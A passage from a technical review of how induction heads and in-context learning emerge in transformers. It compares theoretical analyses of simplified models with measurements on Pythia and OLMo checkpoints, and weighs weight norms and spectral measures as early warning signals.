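4. Multiplying by γ gives the correct label's lead in the classifier. Its lead is *z* over the *N* − 1 wrong labels in the prompt and *z′* over the *L* − *N* labels that are absent.

Each step contains an exponential and feeds into the next. Reddy calls this a set of nested logits and argues that the nesting creates a cliff in the loss.

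Suppose all three strengths start at zero. Then *y*, *z* and *z′* are also zero, the bracket equals *L*, and the loss is ln *L*, which is the loss of a guess among all the labels. The gradient for output strength is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\gamma}=-\,\frac{(N-1)\,e^{-z}\,\dfrac{\partial z}{\partial\gamma}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}\,\dfrac{\partial z'}{\partial\gamma}}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}}.$$

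At the origin, ∂*z*/∂γ = 0 because $e^y-1=0$, while ∂*z′*/∂γ = 1/(2*N* + 1). This leaves

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\gamma}\bigg|_{0}=-\,\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}.$$

For *L* = 32 and *N* = 8, the result is −24/(32 × 17), or about −0.044, so training increases γ from the first step. The gradients for α and β are both zero at first, because γ multiplies everything they affect. If γ grew alone, the loss would fall from ln 32 ≈ 3.47 toward ln 8 ≈ 2.08, the loss from guessing uniformly among the eight labels in the prompt. Once γ is positive, β has a gradient, and once β is positive too, so does α. In Reddy's simulation, γ rose gradually until the loss dropped sharply, and then α and β grew quickly.

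When *L* = *N*, the gradient for γ disappears as well, and the origin becomes a saddle. Close to it,

$$z\approx\frac{\gamma\beta}{(N+1)(2N+1)},$$

so the loss depends on the product of two small numbers, as in the two-weight example of a saddle. The product is positive when both strengths are positive, which leads to the induction circuit. But it is also positive when both are negative. In that case, the target attends less to the correct label than to the others, and the classifier favors whichever label received the least attention. This may be the poorer solution that Reddy's simulations reached from some starting points. Early guessing prevents it by making γ positive before β has moved.

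Language models may not go through this slow phase, in which case its early signal would also be absent. Many of them use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score predictions, so copying a token already raises its probability to some extent. Reddy notes that this kind of weight tying could align the output from the start.

### From thousands of weights to three

Reddy chose the three-number description by hand, but *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives most of it from the training process. The paper's task also consists of item-label pairs followed by a query item, but every prompt uses new random vectors, so memorization doesn't help. A label's position vector is a fixed rearrangement of its item's position vector, which lets the first layer learn to connect the two.

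The network studied by Muşat and colleagues has two attention layers and a linear output layer. Each attention layer places its output beside its input instead of adding the two, which keeps the pieces of information separate. If each vector has *D* components, the network has 28*D*² weights, or 28,672 for *D* = 32. They proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe these weights throughout training.

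The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item and label vectors in the same way gives data that are just as likely as the original, so the average gradient must stay the same. For a block of weights that links items or labels to each other, this means the gradient must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Blocks that link positions can also have one other pattern, the fixed rearrangement that connects items to labels. Weights that all start at zero already have this form, and each training step preserves it. That leaves 3 numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

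Muşat and colleagues based the final reduction, from 19 numbers to 3, on experiments. By the end of training, three of the 19, corresponding to α, β and γ, were much larger than the rest. When the researchers trained only these three and held the others at zero, the circuit formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner.

### Why previous-token attention comes last

Muşat and colleagues then proved an order for the three strengths. Let $T_\alpha$, $T_\beta$ and $T_\gamma$ be the times at which each first reaches 1/2. For long prompts,

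$$T_\gamma<T_\beta<T_\alpha,\qquad T_\gamma=\Theta(N),\qquad T_\beta=\Theta(N^2),\qquad T_\alpha=\Theta(N^2).$$

Here Θ(*N*²) means that the time stays between two fixed multiples of *N*² once *N* is large. All three strengths train together from the start, so no schedule imposes the order. It follows from how much each part can achieve while the others are undeveloped:

- **Output strength** is useful immediately. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole prompt, which includes a little of the correct label. Passing this average to the output lowers the loss slightly, with a gradient of order 1/*N*.
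- **Matching strength** needs an output that uses what the second head fetches. It doesn't need a trained previous-token head, because even evenly spread attention gives each label a faint copy of its own item. That copy has a strength of order 1/*N*, and the resulting gradient is of order 1/*N*².
- **Previous-token strength** sharpens the faint copy. This does nothing for the prediction unless the second head is already using the copy to find matches.

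The equations make this last dependence exact:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\frac{\beta\,(2N-2)}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\;\frac{d\beta}{dt}.$$

In a long prompt, the fraction is close to the matching strength β, at least while the previous-token strength α is small. So α grows more slowly than β until β is about 1, and α ≈ β²/2. When β reaches 0.5, α is only about 0.12. After β passes 1, α grows faster than β, and each speeds up the other's growth.

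Solving these equations for *N* = 32 gives approximately the following trajectory. The attention columns show how much the last label attends to its own item in the first layer, and how much the query attends to the correct label in the second.

| Time | Event | First-layer attention | Second-layer attention | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.00 |
| 22 | γ reaches 1/2 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.99 |
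| 1,010 | β reaches 1/2 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| 1,780 | α reaches 1/2 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| 2,420 | First-layer attention reaches 10% | 10% | 1.9% | 0.98 |
| 2,500 | Loss reaches half its starting value | 65% | 15% | 0.50 |

Muşat and colleagues say that in-context learning has emerged once all three strengths exceed 1/2. In this example, that happens at time 1,780, when the loss has barely moved and the query still spreads its attention almost evenly. The loss drops about 700 time units later. Their emergence time is therefore closer to an early warning than to the point when the network can learn in context.

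Lead time also depends on the choice of scale. Previous-token strength reaches 1/2 about 700 units before the drop, but the corresponding attention doesn't reach 10% until about 90 units before it. On an ordinary graph of attention, the previous-token head would seem to form during the drop. This may be why previous-token attention looked like a coincident indicator in Reddy's runs, although Reddy used a different loss and random starting weights.

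The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- All three strengths start at exactly zero.
- Only these three numbers can change.
- Items, labels and position vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
- The query always asks about the last pair in the prompt.
- Training follows gradient flow on the average loss.

The order probably depends most on the assumption that training starts from zero, because output strength is then the only number with a gradient. Muşat and colleagues checked the order and the *N*² growth in simulations that kept most of these assumptions. They used a threshold of 0.1 for α and β, which made the gap between them easier to see. These results don't establish whether onset times in language models follow a similar law.

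### Orders found by other analyses

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) found the same order experimentally in *Birth of a Transformer*. They generated text from the letter statistics of Shakespeare, but in each sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by a particular character chosen for that sequence. To predict that character, a network had to look back at what had followed the trigger earlier. They simplified a two-layer transformer so that each part of the circuit had its own matrix, then froze different matrices for the first 300 steps.

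Training the two attention matrices did not help until the output matrix had learned its associations. The output matrix could learn them by itself, while attention was still spread evenly. Matching was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than previous-token attention was with the matching matrix frozen, though training both together worked better still. These experiments support the view that the output matrix learns first, followed by matching and then previous-token attention. The theorem is weaker evidence for this order because it only covers training the three matrices one at a time in that same order.

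Bietti and colleagues also found that the previous-token matrix learned the early positions in a sequence much faster than the late ones. A trigger usually appears for the first time near the beginning, so most of the training signal comes from there. A previous-token score averaged over all positions could therefore miss the head's early progress.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) used sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. Each sequence has its own randomly chosen probabilities, which the network must estimate from the prompt. The ideal method is to count which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The paper's smallest model has a matching matrix and a list of weights for looking back zero, one, two or more positions, but no output strength to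 learn.

After one training step from uniform weights, the matching matrix already leans toward the right solution, but the look-back weights favor the current token. The weight for looking back one position becomes the largest only after the second step. Both parts train at each step, so the training procedure doesn't impose this order. But the calculation covers only two steps on two-token chains, and the proof that the model reaches the full solution switches to specially chosen data for the second step. Edelman and colleagues saw signs of the same order in real two-layer transformers, though they describe that evidence as less clear.

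In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) use an algorithm that makes previous-token attention form first. It trains the first layer while holding matching strength at a small positive value $\beta_0$, and only then trains the second layer. The output is fixed and correct throughout. Their main result is that the first layer learns to attend to the right position, because its gradient measures how much information each earlier token carries about the current one. In a Markov chain, the preceding token carries the most. They also show that this gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$, so the first layer could not start learning if matching strength were zero. The same dependence delays previous-token attention in the model of Muşat and colleagues.

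*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to sequences in which a token depends on several earlier tokens. Several first-layer heads each copy one earlier token, and a component between the attention layers selects which copies are useful. Chen and colleagues train the selector first, then the copying heads, and finally the matching strength. They say the stages mainly simplify the analysis, and they report similar convergence when all the parts train together. This shows that joint training reaches the same kind of solution, but the parts could still develop in a different order. The proof also starts each copying head with a slight preference for a different earlier position.

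| Analysis | Order | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Output, then a rapid rise in matching and previous-token strength | Joint training from zero |
| Muşat and colleagues | Output, matching, previous-token | Joint training from zero |
| Bietti and colleagues | Output, matching, previous-token | Freezing experiments; the theorem imposes the order |
| Edelman and colleagues | Matching, previous-token | Joint training for two steps |
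| Nichani and colleagues | Previous-token, matching | Training schedule |
| Chen and colleagues | Selector, previous-token, matching | Training schedule |

Previous-token attention never forms first in the analyses that let the circuit's parts compete, but it may in models trained on ordinary text. In most of the tasks analyzed, attending to the previous token is useful only as part of the induction circuit. In a language model, it can also help directly, since the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone. A previous-token head could therefore form early, before there is any matching to support. This inference still needs to be tested with measurements on language model checkpoints.

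### What to watch in each model

In Reddy's model, the best early sign is context-label accuracy. Measuring it requires no access to the network's internals, and the experiment with *L* = *N* suggests that this early learning helps the induction circuit form. The closest equivalent in a language model would be the total probability given to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, though a rise in this measure wouldn't show when in-context learning will begin. Partial use of the prompt also came before the circuit in the transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained, but there it seems to have caused a delay. Those transformers first learned to predict whichever tokens were common in the prompt, and spent a long plateau doing so. When the researchers changed the data to make this strategy useless, the induction circuit formed much faster.

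In Muşat and colleagues' model, output strength rises too early to predict when in-context learning will begin. When *N* = 32, it approaches 1 within about the first hundred time units, then hardly changes until shortly before the loss drops. Matching strength, β, is more useful because it grows throughout the plateau, at a rate that starts near 1/(2*N*²). The loss takes about two and a half times as long to drop as β takes to reach 1/2. Someone who knew this ratio could forecast the drop about 1,500 time units ahead, when β reaches 1/2 at time 1,010. They would need to read β from the weights or the pre-softmax scores, since the second-layer attention would still look untrained.

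Bietti and colleagues' results suggest that the output matrix forms first and the matching matrix second. They measured each with a recall probe, the share of inputs for which the matrix scores the correct association highest. Because the probe depends only on which score is highest, it can rise while the weights are still too small to change attention much. It requires knowing in advance which matrix will hold which associations. That was possible in their simplified network, but it is much harder in a language model with many heads and embeddings that change during training.

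The matching matrix also changes first in Edelman and colleagues' smallest model, where its diagonal entries grow before the look-back weights favor the previous token. Those weights later develop an alternating pattern, growing for distances of one, three and five tokens even though only a distance of one is useful. For two-token chains, this is roughly because evidence from tokens an odd distance apart points the right way on average across random chains, while evidence from even distances tends to cancel. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in full transformers shortly before the loss dropped, so it might give short notice of the drop on this task.

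In the models of Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, previous-token attention develops before matching strength begins to grow, which makes it the natural signal for forecasting in-context learning. But its lead time there depends on when the researchers chose to switch training stages.

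## Does previous-token attention rise first in public model checkpoints?

Early checkpoints from each of three public model families show at least one head attending to the previous token well above its baseline before the model can copy well from its prompt. The checkpoints are far apart, though, and a study that counts heads differently finds the reverse order in one model. The simplified models also seem to predict the reverse order, but much of that disagreement comes from comparing different quantities.

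### Pythia

Pythia is a set of language models that the research group EleutherAI released to help others study training. Its public checkpoints are from step 0, every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 512 comes after 1.07 billion tokens and step 1,000 after 2.1 billion.

Howe tested five Pythia models with 70, 160 or 410 million parameters. The three measures are the highest previous-token score of any early-layer head, the highest prefix-matching score of any head, and the copy advantage. At step 512, the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its baseline. But the prefix-matching score was 0.019 and the copy advantage was 0.022 nats, so the models could not yet copy. At step 1,000, the prefix-matching score was 0.93 and the copy advantage was 9.7 nats, so the right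 token was typically about 16,000 times as probable on the second copy as on the first.

Both attention scores are shares of a head's attention, so they can be compared directly. Previous-token attention is the first of the two to reach any given threshold between 0.02 and 0.37.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) found the same jump with a different rule. Li identified the previous-token head in each model, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, at the final checkpoint, then traced it back through 22 checkpoints. In both models, the head's score was about 0.01 for the first 0.5 billion tokens, then reached 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Prefix matching and copying followed between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Li concludes that these checkpoints can't show the finer order of events within that window.

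Li's rule needs the finished model, so it can't serve as an alarm during training. Howe's rule works without it and gives the same value at step 512. This agreement is a good check on the measurement but adds little evidence about whether previous-token attention rises first, because the two studies measured some of the same training runs.

More runs are available for previous-token attention alone. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured it in nine runs with different random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott used ordinary English stories instead of random tokens and took the highest average score of any head. The score rose between steps 512 and 2,000, slightly earlier in larger models. Runs of the same size had nearly identical curves, with an average correlation of 0.99, so the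 early rise isn't limited to one seed or to random text. But Trott did not measure induction, so we can't tell from these runs which came first.

The jump also coincides with the start of few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, averaging the induction scores of the top 2% of heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, and few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time. Accuracy then kept rising gradually, while the induction scores soon leveled off or fell slightly.

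### OLMo and OLMo-2

OLMo and OLMo-2 are generations of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because its earliest checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after induction heads had formed. But Howe found that copying was still weak in an OLMo checkpoint at 8 billion tokens.

Howe fixed the thresholds before testing these two families: 0.10 for the previous-token score and 2 nats for the copy advantage. Each family has a checkpoint at which only the previous-token score had passed its threshold:

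| Model family | Checkpoint | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Copy advantage passes 2 nats by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.022 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

OLMo-2 is a clear case because it did slightly worse on the second copy than on the first. OLMo is less clear because it had already begun to copy, with a copy advantage of 0.71 nats, which doubles the probability of the right token. With a threshold of 0.5 nats instead of 2, the checkpoint at 8 billion tokens would no longer separate the two events.

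The gap in OLMo-2 is also very wide. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether OLMo-2 models could copy a label that recurs in the prompt. The 1B and 7B models could already do this at the first checkpoints tested (21 and 42 billion tokens). That fits Howe's result but doesn't narrow down when the ability emerged.

Howe counts seven models across the three families, and previous-token attention rose first in all of them. But the five Pythia models share a batch size and context length, and their training text is closely related, so they are better treated as one case repeated five times than as five independent cases.

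### One head or thirty?

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) seems to contradict this order. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. OLMo 1B reached the induction milestone at 23 billion training tokens and the previous-token milestone at 117 billion.

Xu scores a head by its selectivity, which is its attention to the target position divided by the attention that other positions typically receive. The test sequences have 256 tokens, so a selectivity of 30 means that roughly 11% of the head's attention goes to the target. This is close to Howe's threshold of 0.10, so the two studies set a similar standard for a single previous-token head. However, Howe requires only one head to meet the standard, while Xu requires 30 heads for previous-token attention and only 3 for induction.

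| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 induction heads with selectivity of at least 50 | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| 30 previous-token heads with selectivity of at least 30 | 6 billion tokens | 117 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Specialized previous-token heads at the end of training (selectivity of at least 100) | 8 | 9 | 8 |

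Thirty heads are far more than induction seems to need. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper, removed the specialized previous-token heads listed in the last row. In Pythia 1B, this reduced accuracy on an induction test from 4% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The result in OLMo was similar, but its accuracy was only 1% before the removal. The 30-head milestone thus marks when previous-token attention has spread through the network, which can happen long after the induction circuit has the input it needs.

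The companion paper also dates each circuit by the first checkpoint at which an individual head passes a selectivity of 50 for induction or 100 for previous-token attention. By this rule, both circuits form within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in all three models, which is about 9 to 64 billion tokens for OLMo 1B. The late date of 117 billion tokens, or 3.8% of training, therefore depends on the choice of milestone, even within Xu's own results.

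Changing the rule removes the contradiction, but it does not show that previous-token attention came first. One of the three induction heads in the final OLMo model had already passed a selectivity of 50 at 2 billion tokens, the earliest public checkpoint, so a previous-token head could at best tie with it. The timing of induction is also uncertain, because Xu elsewhere dates its start in this model to about 10 billion tokens. A single head above the threshold doesn't mean that the model copies well. Xu also used a release labeled 1B-0724, which may not be the OLMo model that Howe tested.

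The ties in the other two models come from missing checkpoints. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens. For Pythia 1B, Xu's main comparison skips from 1.1 billion tokens (step 512) to 6.3 billion, but a separate test of measurement noise includes step 1,000. At step 512, the head that became the model's strongest induction head had an induction selectivity of only 3.9. By step 1,000, one head had a selectivity of 125. Induction attention in Pythia 1B therefore seems to have formed in the same interval as in the smaller models.

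Xu's most closely spaced data, from a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and a checkpoint every 200 steps, don't show previous-token attention coming first. Xu dated each head by when its output began to vary strongly from prompt to prompt. The five induction heads reached this point at step 840 on average, and the nine previous-token heads at step 1,556, but the earliest head of each kind reached it at step 800. This is one run, and variation in a head's output isn't the same as attention to the previous token. Still, it's a reason not to assume that the order in Pythia holds everywhere.

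For forecasting, a rule based on the strongest previous-token head is better, because an induction head can work with just one good previous-token head, as long as it is in an earlier layer. In the final OLMo 1B model, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, so two of the three induction heads, in layers 2 and 4, can't use its output. Howe's restriction to early layers helps avoid this problem.

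### Order without dates

Public checkpoints provide very little information about lead time. In the two Pythia models Li measured, the previous-token score passed 0.10 between about step 256 and step 512, and copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. The lead could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 744 steps (about 1.6 billion tokens). In OLMo-2, it could be anything up to about 20 billion tokens, or slightly more if the score passed 0.10 before the 1-billion-token checkpoint.

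Howe also reports leads in checkpoints, which range from one to eight across the five Pythia models. These numbers are hard to interpret because the early checkpoints are unevenly spaced. If Howe used every public checkpoint, the eighth before step 1,000 is step 4, when the network has learned almost nothing. An alarm that early is more likely to reflect noise or a low threshold than a developing circuit.

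All five of Howe's Pythia models started copying in the same interval. Guessing "by step 1,000" for every model would have been right without any measurement, so these models can't show whether an earlier rise in previous-token attention means an earlier onset. Howe reaches the same conclusion and adds that each configuration was run only once.

The second limitation applies to the models Howe tested but not to Pythia as a whole. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten public Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. But these runs have the same checkpoint spacing. If they all begin to copy between steps 512 and 1,000, ten seeds can't date the start of copying any more precisely than one.

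Extra seeds are more useful for abilities that appear later or at more varied times. Baherwani and colleagues gave models a string of digits, then most of the same string again, and checked whether the models ranked the correct next digit first. They dated the ability to the midpoint between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded. The dates varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all the runs with 160 or 410 million parameters did.

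In the run Baherwani and colleagues examined most closely, a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern both appeared in the same checkpoint interval as the ability. Previous-token attention is therefore a coincident indicator at this resolution. But they had selected the heads that mattered most for this task, so another previous-token head could have formed earlier.

They also tested causation by taking the last checkpoint that failed the task and replacing the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, so missing attention patterns largely explain why the earlier checkpoint failed. The test doesn't show which half of the circuit was holding the model back, because the replacement supplied both.

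*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) began with public Pythia models but found the checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 too sparse to follow how induction heads form. It then used a small transformer trained from scratch, with much more frequent checkpoints.

### Why the simplified models seem to disagree

In the model of Muşat and colleagues, previous-token strength develops last. Pythia seems to show the opposite, because its previous-token attention is well developed while its induction attention is still near baseline. But Muşat and colleagues timed this development using strengths measured before softmax, while the checkpoint studies measure attention after softmax.

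The difference can reverse the apparent order, because the second head's attention looks untrained until the first head's attention sharpens. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, with 32 pairs in the prompt, second-layer attention to the correct label has risen from 1.6% to only about 4% when first-layer attention reaches 37%, the value in Pythia at step 512. Previous-token attention therefore comes first in the simplified model too when both models are measured by attention, so the Pythia scores don't refute the theorem.

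A direct test would measure matching strength before the previous-token head has formed. Researchers could take an early checkpoint, replace the developing head's attention with a perfect previous-token pattern, and see whether any later head immediately starts to find matches. In the simplified model, making this replacement when first-layer attention is at 10% would raise second-layer attention from about 2% to about 11%. If matching had not started to develop, the replacement would have almost no effect.

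The length of the lead is harder to reconcile with the simplified model. In the example with 32 pairs, the lead from 10% previous-token attention to the drop in the loss is only about 3% of the total time. Checkpoints as sparse as the public ones would rarely fall inside such a short window, yet both Pythia and OLMo-2 have a checkpoint with substantial previous-token attention and no copying. In Howe's own small transformers, which had frequent checkpoints, the lead was about 15% of the time to onset. The simplified model starts from zero weights and uses gradient flow, and either assumption could affect the lead. Or something else may make previous-token attention develop sooner in real models.

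### Does ordinary text reward previous-token attention by itself?

One possible explanation is that previous-token attention helps predict the training text even before any induction head exists. For example, the word after "States" depends partly on whether the word before "States" was "United". Trott also expects previous-token heads to be useful for prediction on their own, though the study measured only where they attend, not what they contribute.

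Howe's synthetic language is a useful test because a previous-token head helps prediction only in repeated passages. Elsewhere, each token depends only on the one immediately before it, so attending one position back from the current token doesn't help the network predict the next one.

Howe trained ten two-layer transformers on this language with the repetition removed. Their highest previous-token scores were between 0.036 and 0.061, below the threshold of 0.10. This contradicted Howe's prediction that a previous-token head would form anyway. In all 30 runs with repetition, the score passed the threshold before copying began.

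So previous-token attention can come first without a separate reward. This is evidence that ordinary text does not fully explain the order. It also fits the model of Muşat and colleagues, where previous-token attention becomes visible first without a separate reward.

But when Howe changed the language so that the next token also depended on the token before the current one, previous-token heads formed even in runs where induction could not develop. Natural text probably encourages these heads both through induction, because it contains repeated phrases, and directly, because it contains word pairs that help predict what comes next.

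It's unclear how much each incentive contributed to the score of 0.37 in Pythia at step 512. One way to find out would be to train the same model on ordinary text with as much repetition as possible removed from each passage. If the score still reached 0.37 by step 512, previous-token attention would be developing largely for reasons other than copying, and it could rise just as early in a model that never learns to copy.

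## Do weight norms, weight spectra or other attention patterns give earlier warning?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures predicts in-context learning earlier and more reliably than previous-token attention does. Two of them changed early in some models, but the researchers chose which heads to track after seeing the finished network. For several others, the only evidence about timing comes from tasks that don't involve induction.

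| Measure | What an observer must know in advance | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight norm | The norm at which similar runs succeeded | Leads in ordinary grokking runs; untested for induction |
| Directionality of the query-key matrix | How the model encodes position | Coincides with the circuit or lags |
| Participation ratio of a head's outputs | Which head to watch | Leads by one or two widely spaced checkpoints |
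| Composition score | Which pair of heads to watch | Leads in a small model; coincides in Pythia |
| Attention sinks | Nothing | Lag, once they are widespread |
| Attention entropy | Nothing | Coincides in a synthetic task; untested for induction |
| Repetition and parallel representations | Nothing | Start to fall before the loss in a synthetic task; untested for induction |

### The weight norm as a clock for grokking

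The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Anyone with a checkpoint can compute it without knowing anything about the circuit. People treat it as a warning sign because of what happens in grokking. Memorizing the training examples makes the norm large. Weight decay then shrinks it, and accuracy on unseen examples rises as the norm falls.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on modular addition and found that the weight norm at the moment of grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as they varied the share of examples used for training from 30% to 65%. Someone who knew this value could track the falling norm and estimate when grokking would happen. But the value changed with the strength of weight decay and the size of the task, so it has to come from earlier runs with the same settings.

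The researchers then rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The networks grokked at whatever level they held, but higher norms delayed it:

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.5,$$

where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which an ordinary run groks. Under this law, a norm 10% higher roughly doubles the time to grok. The norm therefore affects the timing, but grokking doesn't require any particular norm.

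A forecast that waits for the weight norm to reach its usual value can fail when an intervention changes the norm. Howe tested such forecasts on 466 grokking runs, which included transformers trained on modular arithmetic and simpler networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Some runs had interventions, such as a clamp on the norm, that changed the timing of grokking by up to a factor of 100. In ordinary runs, the norm forecast grokking well. But when Howe fitted a norm-based alarm to ordinary runs only and applied it to runs with interventions, its median lead time fell to zero, because the interventions held the norm at values where no ordinary run had generalized. A probe for the content the network was learning still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning.

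One forecaster that combined several measures had a median lead of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs, or 60% of the delay, but it also failed under the interventions. The interventions disrupted the features that had kept its false alarms low. The content probe didn't depend on those features, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that built similar structure without generalizing. Howe got a better result by pairing the probe with a range of acceptable norms taken from earlier experiments. This combination kept a lead of 12,400 steps under the same interventions and missed no events.

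Grokking can even happen while the norm rises. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, trained a network on MNIST with a small reward for larger weights. The norm kept rising, well beyond the range where earlier work had placed grokking, and the network still grokked. Golechha concludes that the norm doesn't cause grokking. The experiment shows that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but the norm could still affect the timing, as it did in the clamped runs on modular addition.

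The MNIST results may also be weak evidence about other kinds of delayed learning. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) argues that delayed generalization on MNIST is an artifact of unusual training settings, which damage the network's internal representations early in training and leave its final layer poorly matched to them. This criticism applies to Golechha's experiment and to Howe's MNIST runs, which use the same kind of setup.

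In a follow-up on modular addition, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) investigated why a larger weight norm delays grokking. Larger weights produce larger logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Truong held the norm at 1.15 times its usual value, which made grokking take 3.4 times as long. Dividing the logits by a constant to restore their usual size, with the norm still raised, removed 83% of the extra delay in one version of the task and 89% in another. Most of the norm's effect therefore came from the size of the logits, though only with the loss that language models use and not with squared error.

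### Would the weight norm forecast induction?

No published study appears to have tested whether the weight norm predicts when induction begins. The closest evidence is in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which plots the total norm of a small language model throughout training but doesn't use it to make a forecast.

There are good reasons to doubt that the grokking results would carry over to language models. The timing of grokking depends on weight decay removing a memorized solution, but a language model usually sees new text at every step, so it has no comparable period of memorizing a small dataset. Most language models also contain normalization layers, which rescale activations and can cancel the effect of a change in the size of the weights. When Truong and colleagues added such layers to a small transformer,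 the norm of the final output matrix still settled on one value at grokking, but the total norm no longer did.

The total norm is also very insensitive to changes in a small circuit. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, three directions among 28,672 weights account for the induction head. The weights in that model start at zero, but if each started at a random value with a variance of 1/32, the total norm would be about 30. Matching strength, the best early sign in that model, could then grow from 0 to 1/2 while raising the total norm by less than half a percent. Ordinary changes elsewhere in the network would easily hide this increase. The norm of a single head might be more useful, since the theory of saddles predicts that it grows steadily during a plateau, but an observer would have to find the right head.

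### Directionality of the query-key matrix

A head's weights contain more information than their overall size. The match score between positions *i* and *j* is

$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = W_q^\top W_k,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the two positions, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the head's query and key weights. If *M* is symmetric, swapping the two vectors leaves the score unchanged. Attention to the previous token treats the two directions differently, so a head that does this might have a less symmetric matrix. Li measured this with the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of *M*, the factors by which the matrix stretches or rotates vectors:

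$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\operatorname{Im}\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}.$$

*D* is 0 for a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues are all real, and 1 for a matrix that rotates vectors by a quarter turn, whose eigenvalues are purely imaginary. Random matrices score about 0.61, so a high score alone is not evidence that a head has learned anything.

Li tracked this measure across the same 22 checkpoints of two Pythia models used for the previous-token score. Every head began near 0.61. After the induction circuit had formed, the median over all heads gradually fell to between 0.40 and 0.45, while previous-token heads kept their high scores. The previous-token heads therefore stood out mainly because the other heads had changed, and most of that change came too late to be useful as a forecast.

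A related measure moved sooner. Pythia encodes position partly by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on each token's position. Li ranked the heads by how much of this rotating part of the matrix is directional. At step 512, the future previous-token head was in the bottom 4% of its model, although its attention to the previous token had already reached 0.37. By step 1,000 it was in the top 10%. Li concludes that the signature and the behavior appear together at this resolution, but if anything, the ranking at step 512 suggests that attention moved first. In a test Li had planned in advance, the spectrum also failed to identify the future previous-token head before the circuit formed.

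The measure would need recalibrating for other model designs. In GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, the strongest previous-token heads have unusually low directionality instead of high. No single spectral pattern is necessary for the circuit to form. When Li trained small two-layer models with penalties against different patterns, the circuit still formed every time, but 1.4 to 2.9 times later than without the penalty.

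Howe's attempt to forecast grokking from spectra shows that early successes can mislead. A label-free spectral probe gave a validated lead of 34,200 steps, far more than the other methods, but then failed a confirmation test whose rules Howe had fixed beforehand. The probe raised false alarms in new runs that never generalized, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's interventions.

### Variety in a head's outputs

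Xu computed a spectrum from what a head outputs instead of from its weights. The method collects a head's output at the same position in 2,000 prompts and finds the singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much the outputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is then

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

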